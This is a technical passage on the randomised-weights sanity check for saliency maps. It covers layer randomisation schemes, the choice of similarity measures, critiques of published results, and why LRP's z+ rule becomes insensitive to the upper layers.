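The experimenter should pick the images before looking at any maps, preferably at random from data that the network was not trained on. The method's settings also have to stay the same throughout, including the LRP rule for each layer, the value of $\varepsilon$, the reference input, and the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad.

A useful control is to compute every map twice on the unchanged network. With a deterministic method, the two maps should have a similarity of exactly 1. If they don't, dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, may still be on. SmoothGrad gives less than 1 because it adds fresh noise on each run, so the experimenter should reuse the same noise or treat the control value as the highest similarity the method can reach.

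A network's prediction usually changes once its weights are random, so software that explains the highest-scoring class by default will usually switch to another class without warning. This can make a method look more sensitive to the weights than it is, because changing the class can itself change the map. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) measured this effect in *When Explanations Lie* by comparing maps for the true class and a randomly chosen class in an unchanged network. They used structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of visual likeness that is 1 for identical maps. For the methods that responded to the class at all, SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. The tester can avoid this problem by recording the class that the trained network predicts for each image and explaining that class's logit every time.

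The mistake does most harm when the output layer keeps its trained weights, because each class number still refers to the same class. Once the output layer is random, every logit is a random mixture of the same features, but the choice of logit still affects the signs in the heatmap. The largest of a thousand random logits is almost certainly positive, while a fixed one is negative about half the time. When the logit is negative, LRP with the z+ rule gives a map with no positive scores.

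### Which layers to randomise, and in what order

Randomising the whole network at once is the quickest version of the test, and it shows whether the map depends on the learned weights. If the map changes, though, the experimenter can't tell which layers were responsible.

The usual choice is cascading randomisation. The experimenter replaces the output layer's weights with random values, computes the maps, then randomises the next layer as well, and continues to the input. The early steps are the most informative because the lower layers still supply trained features, but the layers that turn those features into a class are now random. A map that stays the same at this stage cannot be explaining the classification. Binder and colleagues' objection applies here too, since some image structure legitimately survives in the trained lower layers.

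A cascade that randomises layers from the input up is much worse at exposing a method that ignores later layers. If a method uses only the first layer's filters, its map changes at the first step of an upward cascade, which makes the method appear sensitive, but stays identical until the last step of a downward one. The upward cascade is better suited to testing whether a map depends on early features, though even then the trained layers above receive activations unlike any they received in training.

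In single-layer randomisation, the experimenter redraws one layer's weights, computes the maps, restores the original weights and moves on to the next layer. This avoids the main drawback of a cascade, where every result after the first reflects several randomised layers. But randomising one layer may barely alter the network's function, as Binder and colleagues found with ResNet-34, so the experimenter should also correlate the logits from before and after randomisation.

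### What to replace the learned weights with

Drawing random weights from the architecture's own initialisation gives an untrained version of the network, which is the natural comparison for seeing what training contributed. For ReLU networks this is often Kaiming initialisation, which gives the weights of a unit with $n$ inputs a variance of $2/n$ so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. The architecture's default initialisation doesn't always work unchanged. *Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026), an attribution paper, points out that the standard software creates its vision transformer with a final layer of zeros. Every logit of that untrained network is constant, so a gradient map is blank.

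Adebayo and colleagues used a different distribution for their small convolutional network, a truncated normal with a standard deviation of 0.01. Kaiming initialisation would give a standard deviation of about 0.044 for the network's last layer, which has 1,024 inputs. They repeated the randomisation with a uniform distribution and reported identical results.

In a ReLU network without biases, the scale of the weights doesn't matter once the maps are normalised. Halving all the weights in a layer halves every score and switches no unit on or off. Scale matters when trained biases remain, because if the random weights are tiny, the biases determine which units are active. It also matters for LRP's epsilon rule. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a unit whose value has shrunk to 0.001 passes on only about 1 per cent of its relevance. Warning signs of a bad scale are logits that hardly vary between images,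 blank maps, and numerical overflow.

Another option is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer. This keeps their exact distribution, including any unusually large values, but destroys their arrangement. If a map changes under shuffling, the change can't be due to a new scale or spread of values. But a shuffled layer still has the trained layer's balance of positive and negative weights, so it keeps something from training. The experimenter must shuffle individual weights, because reordering whole units together with their outgoing connections leaves the function unchanged. Checking whether the logits have changed will catch this error.

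### Biases, normalisation layers and embeddings

A program that redraws the weights may miss many other learned parameters. Batch normalisation, for example, stores a learned scale and shift for each channel, plus a running mean and variance measured on the training images. Adebayo and colleagues redrew these variables too, which is the right approach if the aim is to remove everything the network has learned.

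Keeping the trained normalisation values changes fewer things at once, but the stored means and variances describe the trained network's activations and no longer fit those of the random one. *Playing the Network Backward* kept these values in ResNet-50 and drew new weights for every convolutional and linear layer. The network's output then stopped responding to changes in regions of the image, possibly because of the mismatched statistics. As a result, LIME and KernelSHAP, which alter regions and record the effect, returned constant maps. The paper assigns constant maps a similarity of zero by convention, which is also the value that a method sensitive to the weights should approach. An experimenter who checked only the similarity scores would therefore conclude that LIME and KernelSHAP had passed the test, when the network had simply stopped responding to the changes they made.

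The simplest safeguard is to compare every stored parameter with the original file after randomisation and list any that have not changed. A published test should include that list.

### Repeating the test and plotting it

Similarity varies from image to image and from one random draw to the next. Sixt and colleagues used 200 images and calculated 99 per cent confidence intervals by resampling. Resampling images does not capture the variation between draws, because every image processed by one random network is affected by the same random weights. A better method is to draw several random networks, perhaps ten, average the similarity over the images for each, and measure the spread between networks. The slight rise in SmoothGrad's correlation partway through the *FedXCrop* check could easily have depended on the draw.

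The usual plot shows similarity on the vertical axis and the number of randomised layers on the horizontal axis, with a separate curve for each method. Two reference lines make it easier to read. The first is the control value from the unchanged network. The second is the similarity between maps from two independently randomised networks, which shows how much similarity the image and architecture produce without training. If a method's curve levels off at the second line, its maps have lost whatever distinguished the trained network, even if that line is well above zero. The experimenter should plot signed and absolute maps separately because they can lead to opposite conclusions.

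### The 2018 results and a bug

Adebayo and colleagues ran the downward cascade on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, one block at a time in 17 steps. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format. The convolutional network had 99.2 per cent test accuracy on MNIST, and the fully connected one had 98.7 per cent.

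The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation didn't change on any of the networks, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided-backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients fell in between. In their maps of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks had become random. The rank correlation also stayed high for the absolute maps, but for the signed maps it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Randomising single layers gave much the same results.

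Two years later, Sixt and colleagues got different maps for guided backpropagation and traced the discrepancy to a bug in the 2018 code. The bug had kept the guided-backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The method's formula gave reason to suspect an error. In its last step, guided backpropagation multiplies the signal from the first hidden layer by the first layer's weights, so randomising those weights will almost certainly change the map. If the map stays exactly the same, the program is most likely still using the old weights.

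The correction narrows the 2018 finding but doesn't overturn it. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that guided-backpropagation maps stay identical when the last layer of the classifier VGG-16 is randomised, so the maps still don't depend on the layer that decides between classes, though they do depend on the early filters. Adebayo and colleagues had also published guided-backpropagation maps of a skeletal X-ray from a trained Inception v4 and a completely random one, and the two were virtually indistinguishable. That comparison needs repeating with corrected code, because the random network's early layers were random too.

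### Text and object detectors

Whether an attribution method passes these checks may depend on the kind of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the checks on text and found that the conclusions for images do not transfer directly. They also confirmed that methods which multiply by the input copy its structure into the map, so they give similar results whatever the weights are.

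The network's components can also affect how reliable the heatmaps are. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLUs with softplus, and max-pooling with a smoother operation, the heatmaps had lower infidelity, a measure of how badly they predict the effects of input changes. It is therefore risky to cite a 2018 result for Inception v3 as proof that a method works, or fails, on a network with different activation functions.

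Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, went further and argued that the model matters more than the method. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it, so every map in a comparison has to be computed for the same class score or box coordinate. They tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each on three detectors, using 15 photographs from the COCO dataset of everyday scenes. They randomised each detector from the last layers down and scored the maps out of 7 on six visual criteria, such as whether the texture changed and whether the map still resembled an edge picture.

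All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, an older detector. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5, and both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. This four-point gap between methods on one detector is larger than the two-point gap between EfficientDet-D0 and SSD, so the scores don't really support the view that the choice of model affects the result more than the choice of method.

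Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so guided backpropagation's good score on that model is just the plain gradient's score. On Faster R-CNN, the random network produced a checkerboard pattern that moved across the image, and the shifted grids scored as similar under SSIM.

The standard for passing is also unclear. A method earned an extra point, and counted as passing, if it met any one of the six criteria. One criterion was a change in the range of the scores before normalisation, which almost any random network will produce. Padmanabhan and colleagues state in their results that every method passes, but in their conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 does. The study does show convincingly that experimenters should repeat the test on the network they are using.

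The horizontal axis in that study is another choice to avoid. It runs from 0 to 100 per cent of the weight variables in steps of 25. The first step already covers many layers, so the plot cannot show whether randomising the output layer alone would have changed the map.

### A "full" randomisation that leaves trained weights behind

*Playing the Network Backward* is a good example of current practice because it documents its test in detail. It randomised VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from the output down, with Kaiming initialisation for the weights and small random biases, and measured similarity on 565 images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and its attention layers let each patch take in information from the others. Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every patch. Queries and keys determine how much information one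 patch takes from another, and values contain that information.

In what the paper calls full randomisation, every convolutional and linear layer has new weights, but the normalisation layers keep their trained values. The transformer also keeps its trained positional embeddings, which encode where each patch lies; its class token, an extra vector that collects information for the final decision; and the packed projection in each attention layer, a single matrix that produces the queries, keys and values. This matrix is easy to miss because PyTorch stores it as a bare parameter, so a loop over linear layers skips it. ViT-B/16 has 12 attention layers of width 768, so these matrices hold $12\times3\times768^2$, or about 21 million, of the network's roughly 86 million parameters.

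The table gives some of the rank correlations between absolute maps before and after this randomisation. The alpha-beta row uses $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.092 | 0.254 | 0.027 |
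| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 0.299 | 0.217 | 0.454 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 | Not reported |

The low values are easy to interpret. If replacing three quarters of the transformer's parameters brings the gradient map's correlation down to about zero, the map depends on those parameters, and there is no need to randomise the rest to show this. Values across a row are harder to compare, because in the paper the settings of several methods were chosen separately for each network, according to how well the maps located objects.

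The alpha-beta rule's correlation of 0.454 on the transformer was the highest of any method in the study. The rule may be insensitive to the weights, or it may be picking up what the network still retains from training. The second is a serious possibility because this version of LRP sends all the relevance within an attention layer through the values, and the matrix that computes them was still trained. But the gradient passes through the same matrices, and its maps kept no similarity to the originals, so trained values alone do not preserve a map. Under either explanation, the result counts against using these maps to study the final layer, since that layer was random.

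The paper's second measurement compares the routes that relevance takes through the network instead of the finished maps. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions of routes are identical and 1 when they have no route in common. The distance jumped as soon as the first layer was randomised and levelled off near the value for two independently randomised networks. So randomisation disrupted the backward calculation even where the maps stayed similar. The paper rightly doesn't excuse the maps on these grounds, because users see only the maps.

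Two further runs would separate the explanations for the alpha-beta result. In one, the experimenter would also redraw the packed projections, normalisation layers and embeddings. If the correlation stayed near 0.45, leftover trained weights could not be the reason. In the other, the experimenter would redraw only the packed projections and leave everything else trained, to measure how much the maps depend on them.

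## Scoring how much a map has changed

The rank correlation of 0.454 for the alpha-beta rule on ViT-B/16 is for absolute maps. Another measure, or rank correlation on signed maps, could give a very different number for the same heatmaps. Two of the common measures can be close to 1 even when the order of the features has completely reversed.

### Five measures and a pair of maps

Let $A$ be the map from the trained network and $B$ the map from the randomised one, each with $d$ scores.

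Spearman rank correlation replaces each score with its position in the ranking, $R$, and correlates the two lists of positions:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(R(A),R(B))}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}$$

Rank correlation ignores the distances between scores. The maps $(100,3,2,1)$ and $(4,3,2,1)$ have a rank correlation of 1, although the first assigns almost all the attribution to one feature.

Cosine similarity does use the sizes, and gives 0.76 for those two maps:

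$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i A_iB_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

Unlike a correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract each map's mean first. Two maps that contain only positive scores therefore have a positive cosine similarity even if they have nothing else in common.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the maps one small window at a time and averages the results. Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide. For one window,

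$$\mathrm{SSIM}=L\times P,\qquad L=\frac{2m_Am_B+k_1}{m_A^2+m_B^2+k_1},\qquad P=\frac{2v_{AB}+k_2}{v_A+v_B+k_2}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the mean scores, $v_A$ and $v_B$ their variances, and $v_{AB}$ the covariance. The first factor, $L$, compares the average levels and the second, $P$, compares the patterns. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero. In a window where both maps are almost blank, these constants dominate and the SSIM is close to 1, so a large empty background raises the score.

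The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) method divides each map into cells, 16 by 16 pixels in the 2018 study, tallies the directions in which the scores rise or fall within each cell, and correlates the two maps' tallies. The usual software treats opposite directions as the same, so reversing every sign in a map doesn't affect the result.

Top-feature overlap is the share of the highest-scoring features, often the top 10 per cent, that the two maps have in common. At a 10 per cent cutoff, two unrelated rankings have an overlap of about 10 per cent by chance.

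These measures disagree completely on a row of four pixels whose scores are $(1.0,1.1,1.2,1.3)$ before randomisation and $(1.3,1.2,1.1,1.0)$ after. In the table, the row is one window or cell, and the SSIM constants are zero.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| HOG correlation | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 |
| Overlap of the single top feature | 0 |
| Spearman rank correlation | −1 |
| SSIM | −1 |

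The cosine similarity is high because all the scores are close to their mean of 1.15. Subtracting this mean from both maps changes the similarity to −1. In a sense 0.98 is correct, since both maps give the four pixels nearly equal credit. But display software normally stretches the colours over the range of the scores, so a viewer would see the bright end of the row switch sides.

The choice of measure also matters for real heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passes the randomised-weights test and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail it. Yet on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM curve was among the highest, alongside those of the two methods that failed.

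### Signed and absolute maps

In the 2018 data, integrated gradients looked insensitive to the weights only when maps were compared by absolute value. On the signed maps of Inception v3, its rank correlation fell to about zero, following the same curve as the gradient and gradient-times-input. Dropping the sign therefore accounts for the whole difference in rank correlation between the gradient, which passed, and the other two methods, which had mixed results.

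Randomising the weights changes the gradient in both of those methods but not the factor that multiplies it, so pixels with large values still tend to get large scores, positive or negative. In the extreme case where randomisation keeps the size of every score in a large map but flips the sign of a random half, the absolute rank correlation is 1 and the signed one is about 0.

Adebayo and colleagues had reported that random networks give explanations similar to those of trained ones. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected that the similarity came from two choices in the analysis. The first was ignoring the signs of the scores. The second was specific to integrated gradients, which gives any pixel equal to the reference input a score of zero, whatever the weights are. When a picture's background and the reference are both black, a large block of scores therefore stays at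 zero after randomisation. A tester can leave those pixels out of the comparison.

The objection is sound for methods whose signs are meaningful. If a pixel changes from evidence for a class to evidence against it, the explanation has changed, but a map of absolute values doesn't show this. Many published heatmaps show only absolute values, though, and Adebayo and colleagues were worried about the people who view those maps. Testers should therefore score the version of the map that people will use, and report scores for both versions if they don't know which one that is.

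Averaging signed correlations can also mislead. Under the z+ rule, for example, the sign of a random logit determines the sign of the whole map. If the map keeps its shape, its rank correlation with the original might be 0.9 for one random draw and −0.9 for the next. These average to zero, which looks like a complete loss of similarity, even though every map shows the same picture, sometimes with reversed colours. Plotting the individual correlations reveals the problem.

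### Putting the maps on a common scale

Doubling every score in one map changes SSIM and the mean squared difference, but not rank correlation, cosine similarity or top-feature overlap. The first two measures therefore require both maps to be on a common scale. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to the range from −1 to 1. Binder and colleagues object that this makes the result depend on the most extreme score, which varies widely from map to map.

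Suppose a map has 10,000 scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the largest is about 4. If one pixel's score jumps to 20, dividing by the maximum makes all the other scores five times smaller than before. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing by the square root of the second moment, which is the average squared score:

$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i A_i^2}}$$

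In the example, the same jump reduces the other scores by only about 2 per cent. They prefer the second moment to the more familiar standard deviation because it measures distance from zero, and a score of zero means that the pixel contributed nothing. The standard deviation measures distance from the mean score, which has no comparable meaning. Scaling by the range is still suitable for displaying a heatmap, since colours need fixed limits.

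After this normalisation, the mean squared difference between two maps equals $2-2\cos(A,B)$, so it gives the same information as cosine similarity. Either kind of scaling removes the overall size of the scores, so a map whose scores all grew tenfold would count as unchanged.

### Why noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues proved that noise benefits from the usual scoring, which rewards low similarity. Their theorem treats the scores in a window as random variables with fixed means and assumes that the covariance between the two maps is not negative. In the SSIM formula, the covariance appears only in the numerator of the second factor. That numerator is smallest when $v_{AB}=0$, which leaves $k_2$. The first factor is never larger than 1 in absolute value, because $2|m_Am_B|\le m_A^2+m_B^2$. At zero covariance, therefore,

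$$|\mathrm{SSIM}|\le\frac{k_2}{v_A+v_B+k_2}$$

For scores between −1 and 1, the SSIM constant $k_2$ is usually 0.0036. A map of fresh random numbers has zero covariance with the original map, so if both maps have a variance of 0.1, their SSIM is below 0.02.

The assumption about covariance matters because maps with reversed patterns can have an SSIM well below zero and would then score better than noise. In practice this changes little, because noise still scores close to zero, which testers read as a clear pass. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and the normalised squared difference.

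To check whether high values on their similarity measures mean anything, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random Gaussian maps. The average similarity was −0.0005 by signed rank correlation, 0.0003 by absolute rank correlation, −0.0016 by HOG and 0.0003 by SSIM. These results show that high values do mean something, but also that a useless method would have passed their test on all four measures.

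Noise also lowers the score when it makes up only part of the map. Suppose a method draws the same edge picture whatever the weights are, then adds fresh noise each time with three times the variance of that picture. The maps before and after randomisation will correlate at only $1/(1+3)=0.25$, even though the method makes no use of the network.

In deep ReLU networks, plain gradients vary so erratically that they statistically resemble noise, even though computing them adds no random numbers. Gradient-times-input has the same problem, as do integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to a lesser degree. Binder and colleagues randomised ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 and averaged their results over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The normalised squared difference for the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2, which corresponds to a cosine similarity near zero. This score cannot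 distinguish a method that is sensitive to the weights from one that produces noise, because both would give a value near 2.

### A yes-or-no answer

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's parameters should change its predictions and therefore its explanations. They conclude that the similarity score can show whether randomisation affects the map, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. If one method's score falls to 0.05 and another's to 0.30, the first method's maps may just be noisier. The similarity that remains in the second method's maps may also be correct, because part of the network's behaviour can survive randomisation.

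This conclusion makes the randomised-weights test safer to interpret but less selective. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) examined ten attribution methods, including guided backpropagation, and found that the maps from all ten changed to some degree. A yes-or-no test on a fully random network will therefore reject edge detectors but few methods in use. The test is more demanding if the experimenter randomises only the output layer, because guided-backpropagation maps then hardly change.

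### Averaging away the noise

Hedström and colleagues also proposed two repairs that would allow finer comparisons. The first, Smooth MPRT, makes $N$ noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each copy, and averages the maps before comparing them. If $E$ gives the trained network's map and $\hat E$ the randomised network's, the score is

$$\mathrm{sim}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x+\eta_i),\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat E(x+\eta_i)\Big)$$

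where $\eta_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$ and "sim" is any similarity measure, SSIM in their experiments. If the noise in the maps is independent from copy to copy, averaging 50 maps divides its variance by 50. The noisy edge picture's correlation would then rise from 0.25 to $1/(1+3/50)$, or about 0.94, and expose the method.

On ImageNet photographs, the repair (averaging over $N=50$ copies) strongly raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods, as the noise theorem predicts, but barely changed the SSIM of LRP with the z+ rule and guided backpropagation. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Using 300 copies instead of 50 changed little, which suggests that noise of this kind accounts for a small part of the disagreement between methods.

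Smooth MPRT needs 50 times as many maps, and it also changes the method being tested, because it turns a plain gradient into SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the test blurs the distinction between the two. They add that noisiness is arguably a property of the attribution method, and someone who uses the plain gradient will see the noise that the test removed.

### Comparing complexity instead of similarity

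The second repair, Efficient MPRT, avoids similarity measures altogether. The experimenter randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map has become. Complexity here means the entropy of a histogram. The program sorts the scores into $B$ bins (100 in the experiments), finds the share $p_i$ of the scores in each bin, and computes

$$\xi=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i,\qquad \text{score}=\frac{\xi_{\text{random}}-\xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

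If 90 per cent of a trained network's attribution scores are in one bin and 10 per cent in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random network spreads its attribution scores evenly over four bins, the entropy is 1.39 and the method's score is about 3.3. A positive score counts in the method's favour. An edge detector scores exactly zero because its map stays the same, and a method that draws fresh noise scores about zero because its entropy is equally high for both networks. Noise therefore loses the advantage it has under SSIM.

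The repair assumes that a random network should give a more complex map than a trained one. Hedström and colleagues argue that a random network's output is less certain, so its explanation should contain less information and look more random. But an output spread over the classes doesn't imply a wide spread of pixel scores, and the assumption can fail in several ways.

A histogram does not record where the scores are. If randomisation moved the bright region from a bird's head to a corner of the sky but kept the same set of scores, the result would be zero, as for an edge detector. A random network can also give a simpler map. For example, Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so on a random network it can return a blank map, which has zero entropy. The result is then −1, the lowest possible, even though nothing of the original map remains.

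Entropy can also depend heavily on one pixel if the bins cover each map's own range, the default in common software. The earlier map with 10,000 normally distributed scores has an entropy of about 3.94 with 100 bins. Changing one score to 20 makes the bins three times as wide, so most scores fall into fewer bins and the entropy drops to about 2.85. Binder and colleagues rejected scaling by the range because of this same dependence on extremes.

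The published results also cast doubt on the assumption. Hedström and colleagues included a control method that draws its attribution scores at random. Efficient MPRT improved on the original test by ranking this control lower, but in some settings LRP with the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below the control. Since the control scores about zero, the maps of those three methods gained almost no complexity at most, and may have lost some. Grad-CAM is unlikely to have ignored the weights, because its absolute rank correlation after randomisation was close to zero on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in *Playing the Network Backward*.

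Hedström and colleagues checked whether the scores from all three tests stay stable when the input or the network is disturbed slightly and change when it is disturbed severely. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of attribution methods, Efficient MPRT was the most reliable in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven, so the original test never came first. However, many of the margins were small, and all the reliability scores lay between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is ideal. A test can also be consistent without measuring the right thing. The ranking of attribution methods changed considerably between the original and efficient tests, with guided backpropagation moving above the plain gradient, so a published ranking may depend more on the test used than on the methods themselves.

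### A medical-imaging case from July 2026

Two measures of how much a map has changed can give very different results, as a recent study of medical images shows. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) built a small vision transformer that produces its own heatmap, which he calls intrinsic. The network divides an image into 196 patches and calculates how much evidence each one provides for the class. A softmax then converts the evidence into positive scores that sum to 1. Angelakis randomised all the parameters and compared 28 pairs of maps, four pairs from each of seven datasets.

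The table also includes post-hoc methods applied to the same network. Attention rollout follows the attention weights through the layers, and a variant also uses gradients. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
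| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The intrinsic map hardly changed by cosine similarity, which was 0.963, but it kept about 2 of its 20 highest-scoring patches, the overlap expected by chance. Angelakis correctly concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps with no negative scores. If two unrelated maps have positive scores whose standard deviation is a fraction $c$ of their mean, their cosine similarity is about $1/(1+c^2)$, or 0.96 when $c=0.2$. The observed value is therefore compatible with two unrelated maps that are both fairly flat.

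The same flatness makes another result in the study less impressive. The intrinsic map has a cosine similarity of 0.995 when slight noise is added to the image, which Angelakis counts as stability, but a completely random network reaches 0.963.

The measures also put the methods in nearly opposite orders. Integrated gradients changed most by cosine similarity, but it kept more of its top patches than any other method except attention rollout. Angelakis describes it as the method most clearly sensitive to the parameters under all the measures compared, but the top-patch overlaps contradict this. With only 28 pairs of maps, the small differences in rank correlation shouldn't carry much weight, and the negative values don't establish that the order of the patches reversed.

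### Which scores to report

For most checks, three scores are enough:

- Signed rank correlation, if the method's signs have a meaning, with the individual values plotted as well as the average.
- Absolute rank correlation, which shows whether the same pixels stand out regardless of sign.
- Top-10 per cent overlap, because users of a heatmap mostly look at its brightest parts.

SSIM is worth adding when the tester wants to know whether two heatmaps look alike to a viewer, provided the tester divides each map by the square root of its second moment. Cosine similarity needs a chance value for comparison, which the tester can get by shuffling the pixels of the trained network's map and comparing the result with the original. The same shuffle gives a chance value for the other scores.

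Two further controls are needed because maps can be noisy. The first is to run a method that returns random numbers through the whole procedure, which gives the score a useless method would get. The second is to compute maps on the unchanged network for two copies of each image, each with slight, independent noise added. This noise must be too weak to change the logit noticeably. Computing the map twice for the same image is not enough, because a plain gradient produces exactly the same erratic pattern both times.

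The weights can be said to affect the map only if the similarity after randomisation is lower than the similarity between the two noisy copies. For the method that draws an edge picture and adds noise, both would be 0.25, so its apparent sensitivity to the weights disappears. If another method scored 0.80 between noisy copies and 0.25 after randomisation, noise could not explain the drop, and the tester could conclude that the weights affect the map.

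## Relevance rules that ignore the upper layers

Some LRP maps barely change when an experimenter randomises the output layer, and the similarity measure isn't always the cause. The z+ rule, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions, is itself insensitive to the upper layers. It multiplies together one matrix per layer, and because no matrix has a negative entry, the product gradually loses the information that came from the top of the network.

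The two-feature network shows the effect. At the input $(2,1)$, its hidden units have the values 1 and 3, and its output weights are 2 and 1. Replacing these weights with −1 and 2 leaves the logit at 5, but the network uses its features differently, since the logit near this input changes from $3x_1-x_2$ to $x_1+3x_2$. Gradient-times-input changes from $(6,-1)$ to $(2,3)$, and the cosine similarity of the two maps is 0.41.

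The z+ map changes much less. The first hidden unit's contribution is now negative, so it receives no relevance. The second receives all 5 and passes two thirds of it to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$. The map goes from $(4,1)$ to about $(3.3,1.7)$, and the cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.98.

Other output weights couldn't have changed the z+ map much more. The first hidden unit passes all its relevance to $x_1$, and the second splits its relevance two to one between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets between zero and a third of the total. Any two z+ maps therefore have a cosine similarity of at least 0.89, unless a negative logit reverses all the signs. Gradient-times-input has no such limit, because it adds a multiple of $(2,-1)$ to a multiple of $(2,1)$, and since the multiples can be negative, the sum can be any map.

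### Why depth makes it worse

In matrix form, the z+ rule for one layer is

$$R^{(l-1)}=Z_l\,R^{(l)},\qquad (Z_l)_{jk}=\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_i(a_iw_{ik})^+}$$

Column $k$ of $Z_l$ contains the shares of unit $k$'s relevance that go to each of its inputs, and these shares add up to 1. The heatmap for the whole network is $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n$ times the starting relevance.

In the small network, the columns of $Z_1$ are $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. If we add a second hidden layer with columns $(0.7,0.3)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$, the columns of the product are $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.8,0.2)$, so the share of $x_2$ must be between 0.1 and 0.2. Another layer with the same shares narrows the range to between 0.13 and 0.16. After ten such layers, the range is about two millionths wide, and nothing above them can visibly affect the map.

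*Playing the Network Backward* points out that the z+ rule is equivalent to a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. The walk starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time, and a pixel's relevance is proportional to the probability that the walk ends at that pixel. After enough steps, the end point hardly depends on where the walk was in the upper layers.

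A matrix whose columns all point in the same direction has rank one, and can be written as $C=c\,\gamma^\top$. For any vector $v$ that arrives from the upper layers,

$$Cv=(\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

The upper layers affect only the number $\gamma^\top v$, which rescales the map or reverses its sign. The map's pattern $c$ depends on the image and the lower layers' weights, but not on the weights that decide between classes.

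Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices tends to rank one if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. In their simulations, the product converged exponentially fast. A real network has a limited number of layers, so how close it gets to rank one depends on its architecture. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. A convolution with 1-by-1 filters never mixes positions, so the product converges separately at each position. Overlapping 3-by-3 filters spread the convergence slowly across the image. The upper layers of a convolutional network may therefore still control how bright each region of the heatmap is, even when they can no longer change the pattern inside it.

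### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues tested these predictions on 200 validation images per network. They used a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, as well as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

The random-logit test compares the map for the true class with the map for a random class. If the small network had a second class with output weights −1 and 2, the test would compare the same two pairs of maps as before. The methods that converge gave almost identical maps for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1. On VGG-16, the z+ maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

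Randomising VGG-16's layers from the output down divided the methods into the same two groups. For the insensitive group, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were randomised. A random logit can flip the sign of a z+ map, so Sixt and colleagues compared each original map with both the new map and its inverted version, and kept the higher score.

To see where the information disappears, they replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random numbers and passed it down to the input as usual. They repeated this with other random numbers and computed the cosine similarity of the two results at every layer along the way, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence. If the rule has reached rank one, the two results point in the same or opposite directions. They used five random vectors for each of the 200 images, which gave 1,000 paths.

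| Method | Result on the deep networks |
|---|---|
| LRP, z+ rule | Converged, among the fastest |
| LRP, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | Converged |
| LRP, $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ | Converged considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
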